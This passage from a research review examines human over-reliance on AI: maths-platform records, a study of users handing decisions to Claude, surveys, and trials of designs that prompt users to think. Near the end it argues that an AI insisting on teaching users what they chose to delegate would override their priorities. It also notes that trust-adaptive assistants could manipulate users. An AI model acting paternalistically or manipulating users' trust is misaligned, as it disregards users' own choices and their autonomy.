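| Feeling that the decision is hers | Ask whose decision it was | Ratings of essays, stories, postcards and business documents |
| Being able to defend it | Raise objections when the AI is no longer available | Kosmyna and colleagues asked about essay arguments but reported no results |
| Remembering its source | Ask later who supplied each reason | Zindulka and colleagues tested short ideas and sentences after a week |
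| Accepting responsibility | Report a bad outcome and ask who should answer for it | Joshi and Vogel included one question about responsibility for a story |

Joshi and Vogel averaged the responsibility question with three others, about personal ownership, personal connection and emotional connection. Answers to the four were correlated closely enough that it was reasonable to combine them. But taking responsibility for a harmless short story carries no risk. People's feelings of ownership and connection could easily differ from their willingness to take responsibility when a decision has gone wrong and someone has to answer for it.

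No experiment appears to have compared feelings of ownership between people who were shown an AI's reasoning and people who weren't. Showing the reasoning could increase or reduce ownership. If the manager had received only a name, she would have had to find her own reasons before writing to her colleagues. She might have felt more ownership of those reasons and remembered them better, but they might have had nothing to do with why the AI recommended the applicant. Seeing the reasoning let her weigh an argument and perhaps reject it. If she accepted it and put it into her own words, she would be in the situation where people were worst at remembering whose idea it was.

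The hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues, which gave some participants only the AI's recommendation and others its reasoning too, could test this with a few additions. The researchers could ask participants right after a decision how much it felt like their own. A week later, they could ask for the reasons behind the decision, raise an objection, and ask who had supplied each reason. They could then tell participants that the person they hired had failed, and ask them to divide responsibility between themselves and the AI.

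## Records and surveys of everyday use

Researchers running an experiment choose the task, the AI and when people lose access to it, but in everyday life people decide when to use AI and may do so for years. Evidence about everyday use comes from records of what people did and from surveys in which they describe their habits. Nearly all of it concerns AI help in general, because the researchers didn't know or didn't ask whether people had seen the AI's reasoning.

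### Ten years of maths practice

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.2 million interactions from between 2015 and 2025 on ALEKS, an online maths platform with more than four million students a year. The interactions ranged from Grade 5 (ages 10 to 11) to college algebra.

A fall in study time after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could have many causes, so the researchers compared two types of problem. Word problems are all text, so a student can paste one into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. Graph problems require students to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen, which is much harder to hand over to a chatbot. A general change in students' habits should have affected both types. If students were using AI to get answers, time on word problems should have fallen relative to time on graph problems.

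The researchers estimated that relative change with the following model:

average log time = topic effect + quarter effect + β × W × t

W is 1 for word problems and 0 for graph problems, and t is the number of quarters since ChatGPT's release. The topic effect accounts for some topics always taking longer, and the quarter effect accounts for anything that sped up or slowed down all problems at once. β is the extra change per quarter in time on word problems, and for college students it was −0.0284. After eleven quarters, they were spending about 27% less time on word problems than they would have if time on both types had changed at the same rate (e^(11 × −0.0284) = 0.73).

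| | Relative change in time on word problems | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College algebra | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

The gap opened because students got through word problems faster, while time on graph problems stayed stable. The larger falls among older students are consistent with AI use, since older students do more of their work alone and can use chatbots more freely. But the Grade 5 estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of almost 9%.

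The headline figures are estimates for the last quarter that assume a steady decline. When Rismanchian and colleagues instead assumed a single drop at ChatGPT's release, they found a fall of 10% for college students and 14% for high school students. A curved trend fitted the data best and gave a final fall of about 42% for both groups. The researchers preferred the straight line because the curve implied that students at first took longer on word problems after ChatGPT's release. Every model shows a fall by the end, but its size depends considerably on the model.

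### Supervised and unsupervised tests

More than 400 American colleges use a version of ALEKS to decide which maths course new students should take. Students take this placement test either with or without supervision. Rismanchian and colleagues used 12.2 million response times from these tests to see whether the change depended on supervision.

They also looked at whether students answered correctly. They used only questions the platform had assigned at random, because it normally chooses questions based on how well a student is doing. That left 6,698 answers from supervised tests and 3,223 from unsupervised ones. Most of these students had already taken the test once and had a chance to practise on the platform.

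| Word problems relative to graph problems, after eleven quarters | Unsupervised | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Time per question | −11.6% | no change |
| Odds of a right answer | +85% | −25% |

A 25% fall in the odds of a right answer means a smaller fall in the percentage of right answers. If students would otherwise have got 60% of the word problems right, their odds would fall from 1.5 (60 to 40) to 1.125. That corresponds to about 53% right, a loss of about 7 percentage points.

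That estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds. Assuming a single drop instead of a steady decline gives an estimated fall of 18%, with a margin of error that includes no change.

### Rival explanations

Students are unlikely to have become faster because they got better at word problems, since that should also have made them faster under supervision. A change to the platform is also an unlikely explanation, because ALEKS did not add an AI tutor or new hints during the period, and most other changes would have affected supervised students too.

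Students sped up only on word problems and only without supervision, and their answers in the unsupervised tests improved. AI use during the test explains both the speed and the improvement. If students had instead become less willing to read long questions when nobody was watching, that would explain the speed, but students who skim questions should get more of them wrong.

The fall in supervised scores is harder to attribute to AI, because it could have a different cause from the rise in unsupervised scores. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that no plausible alternative predicts both changes. However, many students who took the test in 2024 or 2025 had been at school during the pandemic closures. If those closures harmed their grasp of word problems more than their grasp of graphs, supervised scores would have fallen even if nobody had used AI to study. Unsupervised scores could still have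 risen because students used AI on the test itself. The make-up of the supervised group may also have changed, since colleges decide who has to take the test under supervision.

The researchers never observed anyone using AI, and they could not link a student's practice to that student's later test. Four of the five work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth did an internship there. Their records are strong evidence that many older students began using AI to finish word problems, but much weaker evidence that these students learned less as a result. Support for a loss of learning comes from the randomised trials in which students practised with a chatbot and then did worse without it.

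A chatbot usually gives worked steps with the answer to a maths problem. The records can't show whether students read those steps, so they can't show whether visible reasoning limited the damage or added to it.

### Judgements and actions handed to Claude

Chatbot conversations reveal more than response times do, because they include what people asked for and how they replied. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

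Sharma and colleagues looked for "disempowerment potential", which they divided into three risks: that a user would come to hold false beliefs, adopt value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their own values. The last two are especially relevant to detachment. The researchers counted cases in which users delegated moral judgements to Claude, such as whether a partner was "toxic", and cases in which they delegated decisions or actions involving their values, such as what to write in a break-up message.

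One Claude model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". A conversation would be rated mild if the user asked whether to send a message now but kept control of the decision, and moderate if the user regularly handed over significant but isolated decisions. A severe rating required the user to hand over many decisions and actions in different parts of life. The table gives the approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the research.

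| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of false beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Handing over value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Handing over actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases were rare, but moderate handovers of actions were about 50 times as common as severe ones. Someone could let Claude make one important decision and be completely detached from it without coming close to the severe category. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe on at least one of the three risks, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

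These rates depend on how accurately the model classified conversations. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating. That is a lenient test with only four levels, since a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Severe cases are also so rare that if the model wrongly gave 1 in 10,000 ordinary conversations a severe rating for handing over actions, those mistakes would account for about 60% of the severe cases it found. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

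### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 Claude.ai conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three risks, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment were more likely than average to get a thumbs up. People who leave ratings may not be typical users, but the result suggests that many people like having a judgement or decision made for them.

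Users gave lower ratings than average when there were signs that they had actually adopted a judgement or taken an action that wasn't true to their values. Anthropic's summary calls this a reversal of the usual pattern. But the researchers often identified such cases by looking for expressions of regret, and people who say they regret following advice tend to rate it badly, so the lower ratings don't show that most people who act on Claude's advice come to dislike it. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave higher ratings than average, perhaps because they hadn't realised the beliefs were false.

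Some users returned to Claude after sending partners or relatives messages it had drafted. One summary of about 50 such cases includes the phrases "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". A model wrote these summaries to protect users' privacy, so the phrases illustrate what people said and may not be exact quotations. Still, "it wasn't me" directly expresses detachment from something a person chose to do. About 1 in 5,600 conversations showed signs of actions like these, which conflicted with the person's own values.

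### What a transcript leaves out

A chat transcript may not show how much thought a user gave to a decision or whether they acted on it. Suppose a woman asks Claude to write a message ending a relationship, replies "perfect, I'll send this" and closes the window. She may have spent a month thinking about the break-up and only wanted help with the wording, or she may have asked on impulse and barely read the draft. She may also have changed her mind and never sent it.

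Even forty messages about a break-up may not show whether someone is testing the advice carefully or looking for reassurance. Sharma and colleagues looked at conversations individually, so they couldn't see whether the same person started another one the next day. They consider their figures for actual harm a lower bound, because many people who regret an action will never tell Claude. They recommend interviewing users and following them across several conversations.

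Their ratings also don't distinguish between users who read Claude's reasoning and users who read only its answer. A transcript might include the reasoning without showing whether the user read it.

### Surveys of workers and students

Researchers can ask people about thinking that a transcript doesn't record. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used AI at least once a week. They supplied 936 examples of using it in their jobs. According to THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025), workers with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking about its output, and those with more confidence in their own skills reported more.

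Thinking less critically isn't necessarily a mistake, since some output isn't worth checking. Lee and colleagues also found that AI shifted people's thinking toward verifying information, fitting the AI's responses into their work and overseeing the task.

*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Students who trusted AI more used it more routinely, and those who used it more reported less engagement with their coursework. Students one standard deviation above average in AI use scored 0.66 standard deviations lower on reflection, 0.41 lower on critical thinking and 0.21 lower on the need to understand. Choudhuri and colleagues detected no difference in this pattern between junior and senior students, or between those with more and less experience with AI.

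Some of the printed statistics contain errors. For example, the confidence interval for the −0.21 result is printed with the wrong sign, as +0.09 to +0.34. The researchers say they are reporting associations rather than causation, but they also write about the "effects" of AI use. They suggest that it could create a self-reinforcing cycle of "cognitive debt", which a survey taken at one point in time can't show.

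### The Gerlich survey and its correction

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom and found that those who used AI more had lower scores for critical thinking. Cognitive offloading appeared to account for part of the relationship. But the offloading questions were about search engines, smartphones and other digital devices, so they measured general digital habits more than how much people handed their reasoning over to AI.

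The size of the main correlation is unclear because one table gives −0.49 and the next gives −0.68, without explanation. The sample was also unusual, as Gerlich recruited people through social media and nearly half had doctorates.

In September 2025, the journal published Gerlich's *Correction* (2025), which replaced one table. The table was supposed to show how often different groups did activities that require deep thinking, such as reading books or debating, but the original version was a copy of another table, on critical thinking scores. Gerlich stated that the scientific conclusions were unaffected.

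The correction's new table still has the same main figures for education as the table on critical thinking, although the two tables are about different outcomes. According to these figures, education explains more than 80% of the variation in how often people did deep-thinking activities, but another test in the paper implies about 2%. These errors don't directly affect the correlation between AI use and critical thinking, because neither table includes AI use. For the same reason, the table on critical thinking can't be evidence about the effect of AI use, though Gerlich cites it as such. The survey deserves much less weight than its large sample suggests.

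### Which came first

An engineering student might report in a survey that she uses AI for most assignments and rarely asks herself whether she understands them. She may have worked through every problem before she started using AI, then gradually lost the habit. Or she may never have liked working through problems and started using AI to avoid it. Or she may have taken a night job that left her too tired to reflect on her work and also gave her a reason to use AI.

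She would give the same questionnaire answers in each case, but taking the AI away would have different results. In the first case she might return to her old habit, in the second she might copy from a friend, and in the third she might hand in nothing. A correlation across hundreds of students could come from any mixture of these cases.

Trust raises a similar problem. People who trust AI may check it less, but people who check it less will also notice fewer mistakes and so may trust it more. Following the same students from before they started using AI would show which change came first. Randomly giving some of them access would be better still, because students with night jobs would then tend to be spread evenly between the two groups.

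### Reported thinking and measured thinking

All three surveys measured thinking by asking people about it. In Gerlich's survey, the score for critical thinking came from eight questions, including how often people evaluate their sources and how confident they are that they can recognise fake news. Gerlich says the questions draw on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, but that test requires people to analyse arguments and evaluate hypotheses, while people could get a high score in the survey without doing either.

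People also apply different standards when they rate their own thinking. A careful historian who knows how many sources she has skipped might say she compares sources "sometimes", while someone who glances at two headlines might say "always". If AI made people more aware of their own shortcuts, their ratings could fall even if their thinking stayed the same. Ratings could also rise without any change in thinking if fluent explanations made people feel they had thought hard. In the live-chat experiment, people who reported more careful thinking overestimated their scores slightly more than others did.

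Some people may not want to admit how much they use AI. Rismanchian and colleagues describe an earlier study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those who showed clear signs of using AI denied it. If heavy users understate their use, a survey could make the link between AI use and thinking look weaker or stronger than it is, depending on which of them understate it most.

### Agreement and conflict

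Records, surveys and experiments show that people often do less of the work themselves when AI is available. Students spent less time on problems they could paste into a chatbot, and both students and workers reported thinking less when they trusted AI more. The best evidence that this can reduce learning comes from the trials that took AI away. However, some of those trials found gains when students used AI to understand material. The surveys by Gerlich and by Choudhuri and colleagues could easily miss such gains, because they relate thinking to overall AI use and don't separate students who ask for explanations from those who copy answers.

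As in the experiments, people's approval is a poor guide to whether AI has helped them. Claude users gave unusually high ratings to conversations in which they risked giving up their own judgement.

Records and surveys differ on how much students' behaviour has changed. Rismanchian and colleagues cite surveys in which American high school students reported about as much cheating after ChatGPT's release as before it. Yet in the ALEKS records, high school students sped up by around 30% on the problems easiest to hand to AI. Both findings could be true if students don't regard using AI for practice as cheating. Otherwise the records are more believable, because students had no reason to try to make their response times look good.

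The low rates of severe cases on Claude.ai don't show that ordinary over-reliance is rare, and they can be reconciled with the experiments in which people followed around 80% of a chatbot's planted mistakes. Those experiments counted only the occasions when people consulted the AI and it was wrong, whereas Sharma and colleagues counted all conversations, including the many in which Claude was right or the user only wanted help with code. They were also looking for something different. A student who pasted in a maths problem and copied the answer would probably be rated "none", because the task was technical and did not involve the student's values.

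The studies disagree most about how much people check AI answers. The knowledge workers said that checking was a large part of their thinking when they used AI, but most people in the experiment with the fictional chatbot Theta never opened a source, even though some answers came with links. The workers may have been more careful because their jobs depended on the results. They may also have been more likely to remember the times they checked than the times they didn't.

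## Trials of designs meant to keep people thinking

Developers can try to make people check AI answers more carefully by changing when an answer arrives, how much of the reasoning it includes, or how the assistant behaves over a session. Many of these designs use cognitive forcing features, which make people think before or while they receive an answer. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt doctors who might otherwise act on a first impression.

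These designs are easy to overrate, because anything that makes people suspicious of an AI will reduce over-reliance, even if it makes them reject every answer. A good design has to reduce acceptance of wrong answers by more than it reduces acceptance of right ones.

### Waiting, asking or deciding first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. They showed 199 people photos of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested a swap and estimated how much carbohydrate it would cut. The AI was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates, so people could catch the mistake by looking at the photo.

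Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and its explanation immediately. In the three forcing designs, people had to press a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
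| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (calculated) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

With forcing, people followed 48% of the AI's wrong suggestions about which ingredient to remove, compared with 64% when they saw the explanation immediately. But even with forcing, people did much worse on those questions than people without AI.

Buçinca and colleagues report no separate scores for questions on which the AI was right. The last row follows from the other two, because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions:

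score when AI right = (score on all questions − 0.25 × score when AI wrong) / 0.75

Forcing appears to have lowered that score by about 5 percentage points, though a difference this small could easily be due to chance. If the drop is real, forcing would reduce overall accuracy with any AI that is right more than about 80% of the time.

The three forcing designs did not differ detectably, so the experiment can't show whether deciding first works better than waiting. But deciding first doesn't remove the influence of visible reasoning. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, all the hiring managers had to decide before they saw the AI's decision, and those who then saw its reasoning still agreed with it more often than those who didn't.

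Buçinca and colleagues also conclude that people liked the most effective designs least, but the evidence comes mainly from correlations. People who did better on the questions the AI got wrong trusted it less and were less keen to use it again, which could just mean that they had noticed its mistakes. Average trust was 3.7 out of 5 with the forcing designs and 3.9 without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. People did find the forcing designs more complex.

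The benefits also depended on how much people enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct swaps from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy it more. Among those who enjoy it less, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Forcing helped both groups by more similar amounts with the easier half of the task, picking which ingredient to remove.

### Newer tests of cognitive forcing

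A language model can show its plan for a piece of writing before it produces the text, but users may approve a poor plan as readily as a poor answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested cognitive forcing designs on 214 people who reviewed such plans. The "Assumptions" design, which targets the plan's argument, reduced over-reliance the most without making the task more demanding. But people found another design, "WhatIf", more helpful, much as people preferred some of the less effective formats for showing reasoning.

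In a 373-participant experiment reported in *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of whether psychiatric patients were at risk of violence. The designs helped least with participants who enjoy thinking less. One possible reason for the failure is that people who are made to pause can check for rice on a plate by looking, but have no similar way to check whether a patient will become violent.

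*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) criticises forcing on different grounds. Even when a system withholds its recommendation at first, it still explains its own choice, so the person judges one option instead of comparing several. The paper proposes that systems should help people evaluate their own hypotheses.

### Leaving out part of the explanation

Another way to make people think is to give them an incomplete explanation and let them work out the rest. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested this with two experiments. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw the AI's suggested solution, and some also got a full or partial explanation.

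In both experiments, people who saw a partial explanation accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw none, and people who saw the full explanation accepted fewer still. If leaving out part of the explanation makes people think harder, the extra thought did not make up for the missing information.

These tasks may have favoured full explanations because people could check the answers, as they could with the mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that explanations can reduce over-reliance without forcing if they are easy enough to check. Someone who sees every link in a suggested path can add up the lengths, and hiding half of the calculation makes that harder. Readers might lose less when part of an argument is hidden if they couldn't have checked the argument anyway, but neither experiment included an argument of that kind.

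De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, reports that participants engaged with the partial explanations when they felt able to reason for themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. Partial explanations may therefore be least effective on the problems where people most need help.

### Steps that people can inspect and edit

Reasoning models usually finish their reasoning before users can object to any of it. In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) built Hippo, a system that lets users intervene earlier. It divides a DeepSeek R1 trace into a branching diagram of topics that grows on screen as the user watches. Users can add, rewrite, delete or regenerate any part. When the reasoning depends on information about the user that the model lacks, Hippo pauses the diagram and prompts the user for it.

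Sixteen people used Hippo for one personal dilemma and an ordinary text trace for another. They could edit both. One dilemma was whether to step in when ageing parents can no longer manage their money but resent any help. Participants rated each system from 1 to 7.

| | Editable text | Hippo |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 |
| Awareness of its assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 |
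| Confidence in their decision | 5.06 | 6.06 |
| Caution when reading the answer | 3.56 | 4.31 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in caution. Seven people said that Hippo made them more cautious about the final answer, and seven said it made them less cautious. One of those who became less cautious had spent longer on the reasoning and therefore trusted the answer to reflect their feedback. An interactive design could plausibly backfire in this way, because people who have corrected one step may feel that they have checked the whole argument.

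The dilemmas had no right answers, so Pang and colleagues could not measure over-reliance. Their most useful finding may be that people seldom edited the reasoning unless the system asked them something. With the ordinary trace, only four of the 16 participants added anything about their own experiences or opinions. One said, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start". The questions gave people a place to start, and everyone answered some of them. Hippo may have reduced detachment by making people feel that the conclusion was more their own, but the questionnaire covered control and confidence, not ownership.

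Students found more mistakes with Zhou and colleagues' diagram, which let them step through the reasoning but not question or change it. The diagram's layout also differed from plain text, so the result doesn't show that interaction itself helped.

Zhou and colleagues overstate their results when they interpret them as evidence of more appropriate reliance, because each student saw only one correct solution that they could have wrongly rejected. The paper also reports the same test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for students' judgements, for finding the faulty step and for time taken. Three different sets of data would almost never give identical results, so at least two of these are probably errors.

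### Questions in place of statements

An assistant can also turn its reasoning into questions, so that the person has to draw the conclusion. For example, it can ask whether something else might explain a correlation, instead of stating that the argument confuses correlation with cause.

In 2023, Valdemar Danry, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 204 people to judge whether short arguments on divisive topics were logically valid. People recognised flawed arguments better when the AI asked a question than when it explained the flaw. That is encouraging for engagement, but the AI in this experiment was always right. A leading question from an AI that is wrong could mislead people just as effectively, and they might hold the false conclusion more firmly because they had reached it themselves.

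De Jong points to a set of Socratic questions that other researchers wrote for doctors who use AI. He worries that people who see such questions every day may learn to give acceptable replies without thinking, just as computer users dismiss familiar warnings. Or they may stop thinking critically unless the software prompts them.

### Assistants that respond to a user's trust

A prompt that helps someone who believes everything an AI tells them can harm someone who already doubts it. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) therefore tested assistants that changed their behaviour as a user's trust rose and fell, in *Adjust for Trust*. Lay people answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions. Each person worked through 30 problems. For each one, they decided on an answer before and after seeing the AI's, then learned the correct answer and rated their trust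 in the AI from 0 to 10.

Both high and low trust in the AI predicted mistakes. Among doctors who had first reached a different diagnosis from the AI's, those with high trust switched to 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when trust was higher.

The adaptive assistant gave arguments for its answer when trust was below 5 and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. The AI was simulated in most of the experiments, but one used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the science questions. Thirty people used the adaptive version and 30 used the ordinary one. The table again covers only cases in which the person and the AI first disagreed.

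| | Ordinary assistant | Adaptive assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted when trust was low | 34.9% | 55.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct final decisions when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The adaptive assistant made people more willing to accept right answers at some moments and less willing to accept wrong ones at others. A general increase in suspicion could not have produced both effects. People who always saw arguments for the AI's answer improved less than those who used the adaptive assistant, and the doctors among them made worse decisions than doctors who saw no arguments.

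Srinivasan and Thomason also tested pauses. They made people wait ten seconds before deciding, but only when their trust in the AI was high, and this improved their decisions. A ten-second message that the AI was thinking, shown when trust was low, did not help. A pause seems to be more useful when people can think about an answer already on the screen than when they are waiting for one.

The comparisons at low and high trust are less reliable than a fully randomised comparison. An assistant that changes how much people trust it also changes who later reports low or high trust, so the groups may contain different kinds of people. Each group also had only 20 to 30 people, so a few unusual participants could strongly affect the results.

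A commercial assistant would face two further problems, because users rarely learn the right answer after each question and few would rate their trust 30 times in a row. The researchers tried to infer trust from how well the AI and the user had been performing, but none of their methods could reliably identify moments of low or high trust.

An assistant that argues for its answer only when the user has doubts is choosing its arguments for their effect on the user. The aim here was better decisions, but a company could use the same information about users' trust to sell more. Srinivasan and Thomason recognise the risk of manipulation and recommend telling users that the assistant is tracking their trust.

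### Whether people simply reject more

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested whether such designs improve people's judgement or only make them more reluctant to follow an AI. They asked 400 people to answer two hard LSAT reasoning questions and count the beans or sweets in two photos of jars. Everyone answered, saw advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. The researchers deliberately made the LSAT advice wrong half the time.

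One group saw ordinary advice with an explanation. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw it with coloured highlights on the words the model was least certain about. A fourth saw an argument that supported an answer without stating it. The table covers LSAT questions on which people initially disagreed with the advice.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap |
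|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Highlighting and leaving the answer unstated both reduced over-reliance significantly. Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance by dividing the share of right advice people followed by the share of wrong advice they followed. Only the reminder clearly improved that ratio (p = 0.04), and none of the designs detectably changed how many of people's final answers were right.

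The ratio is a lenient test because it rises even when acceptance of right and wrong advice falls by the same number of points. If people went from following 66% of right advice and 56% of wrong advice to following 46% and 36%, the ratio would rise from 1.18 to 1.28, but they would be no better at telling right advice from wrong by the measure in the last column. Even on this lenient test, highlighting and unstated answers did not detectably improve appropriate reliance.

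The last column is slightly more favorable to the designs, since the gap between how often people followed right and wrong advice grew with every one. On these figures, people were not rejecting advice indiscriminately, but the experiment was too small to show whether the improvement was real. Buçinca and colleagues' results look similar. Forcing reduced the share of right suggestions that people followed from about 72% to 67% and the share of wrong ones from 64% to 48%, so the gap grew from about 8 percentage points to 19.

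The jar task is a clear case of people rejecting more advice overall. The design that left the answer unstated omitted the last step of the calculation, so people had to do it themselves to find the AI's estimate. The share of people who moved more than halfway towards that estimate fell from 80% to 45% when the advice was good and from 61% to 45% when it was bad, so people no longer distinguished between the two. Many may have decided that working out the estimate wasn't worth the effort.

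Whether it is worth rejecting some right answers to avoid wrong ones depends on how often the AI is right when it and the user disagree. In the LSAT figures, leaving the answer unstated led people to miss 8 right answers in 100 and avoid 19 wrong ones in 100. Withholding the answer would do more harm than good if the AI were right in more than about 70% of disagreements (19 / 27). A strong model probably exceeds that rate easily when a lay user disagrees with it about logic, but it may not when a doctor disagrees with it about her own patient.

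Unlike the other designs, the reminder seemed to help whether the advice was right or wrong. It was also the simplest design and added almost no reading time. But this result comes from two LSAT questions, and the reminder did not improve the ratio for the jars. Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing a warning that never changes. Users of commercial chatbots have seen standing disclaimers for years, so the effect on them may already have worn off.

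### Time, annoyance and uptake

Bo and colleagues found that all three designs made the AI seem less helpful. When the advice about the jars left the answer unstated, people also spent nearly twice as long on it as on their first attempt.

Making people wait prevents fewer mistakes as models improve. Suppose a 30-second wait reduces acceptance of wrong answers by 16 percentage points, as forcing did in the meal experiment. Over 100 answers, people spend 50 minutes waiting. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the wait prevents four mistakes, or one for about every 12 minutes of waiting. If the AI is right 98% of the time, it prevents about a third of a mistake, or one for more than every two and a half hours. That much waiting could still be worthwhile for drug doses, but it would be unreasonable for recipes.

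A design that makes people wait doesn't necessarily make them think. Xu and colleagues argue that interfaces should deliberately introduce friction, for example by having several AI agents disagree in front of the user. But they concede that eye movements can look the same whether a person is comparing two arguments or is confused, so they recommend also measuring pupil size and brain activity. A simpler test would be to ask people afterwards to explain the disagreement. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people judged correctly no more often with arguments on both sides than with a reasoning trace.

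Many people also won't use an optional feature. Of the 16 people who tried Hippo, nine said they rarely looked at the reasoning when they used AI, and two said they never did. A design that depends on people opening the reasoning will mostly reach those who already check. Compulsory designs reach everyone, but de Jong points out that employers judge many professionals by their output, and that a company can switch to a rival tool that gives the same answers without the delay. He also notes that experts may find it demeaning to be treated as if they haven't thought about a problem.

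Nearly all of this evidence comes from single sessions, which are too short to show how forcing designs affect people over several years. These designs might help people keep a skill by making them practise, even if the effect on immediate decisions is small. They might also become a routine that people click through.

### Rules for how models behave

Developers can also give the model guidance on when to encourage people to think. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, accepts forms of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but if they have said they want to improve their programming, Claude should take that into account. It also says people can reasonably depend on sources they can't check, such as a good doctor or an encyclopedia, as long as the source is reliable and their trust depends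 on how reliable it is. This is close to the distinction between justified deference and surrender.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, has listed human agency as one of five values since October 2026. Its foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and it treats a person's instructions as usually the clearest sign of what they value. These two values can conflict when a student asks only for the answer to her homework, because following her clear instruction may leave her less able to do the next problem.

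Study modes avoid some of this conflict by letting users say that they want to learn. The one OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT in July 2025 guided students with questions and hints before giving a full solution, and students could turn it off at any point. Google and Anthropic offer similar modes. The option to turn a study mode off makes it acceptable to people who want quick answers, but it also lets a tired student with a deadline leave the mode just when it would make her do the work.

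None of the trials described here tested whether rules like these change how much users think. The closest evidence, from tutoring, is mixed. The guarded tutor in Türkiye did better than a plain chatbot, but hints did worse than immediate answers in Cao and colleagues' trial. A direct test would give people the same model with and without the guidance on reliance, then compare what they could explain a week later. It would also need to record how many people switched to another assistant.

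### Who should decide how much to delegate

Adults decide which parts of their lives to understand and which to leave to others. A person who has an accountant do her taxes isn't failing at anything, and she may spend the time she saves on work she cares about more. An AI that insisted on teaching her tax law would put its developer's priorities ahead of hers. It would probably misjudge her too, since it lacks information about what she has already thought about and how much time she has.

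This argument is strongest when people know what they are giving up and bear the consequences themselves. Shen and Tamkin's programmers seem to have known that they were learning less with AI, and an adult who knowingly makes that trade has little need for a forced pause. The argument is weaker for the English pupils who preferred the chatbot to taking notes, because they thought it more helpful even though they learned less from it. Telling people about such results would respect their choice more than making them wait 30 seconds for every answer.

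The argument is weaker when a mistake would harm someone else. A doctor who accepts an AI's diagnosis without thinking risks her patient's health without the patient's consent. A hospital can reasonably require her to record her own diagnosis first, just as it requires checklists before surgery. But it should also count how many correct AI diagnoses the requirement leads her to reject, because those mistakes can harm the patient too.
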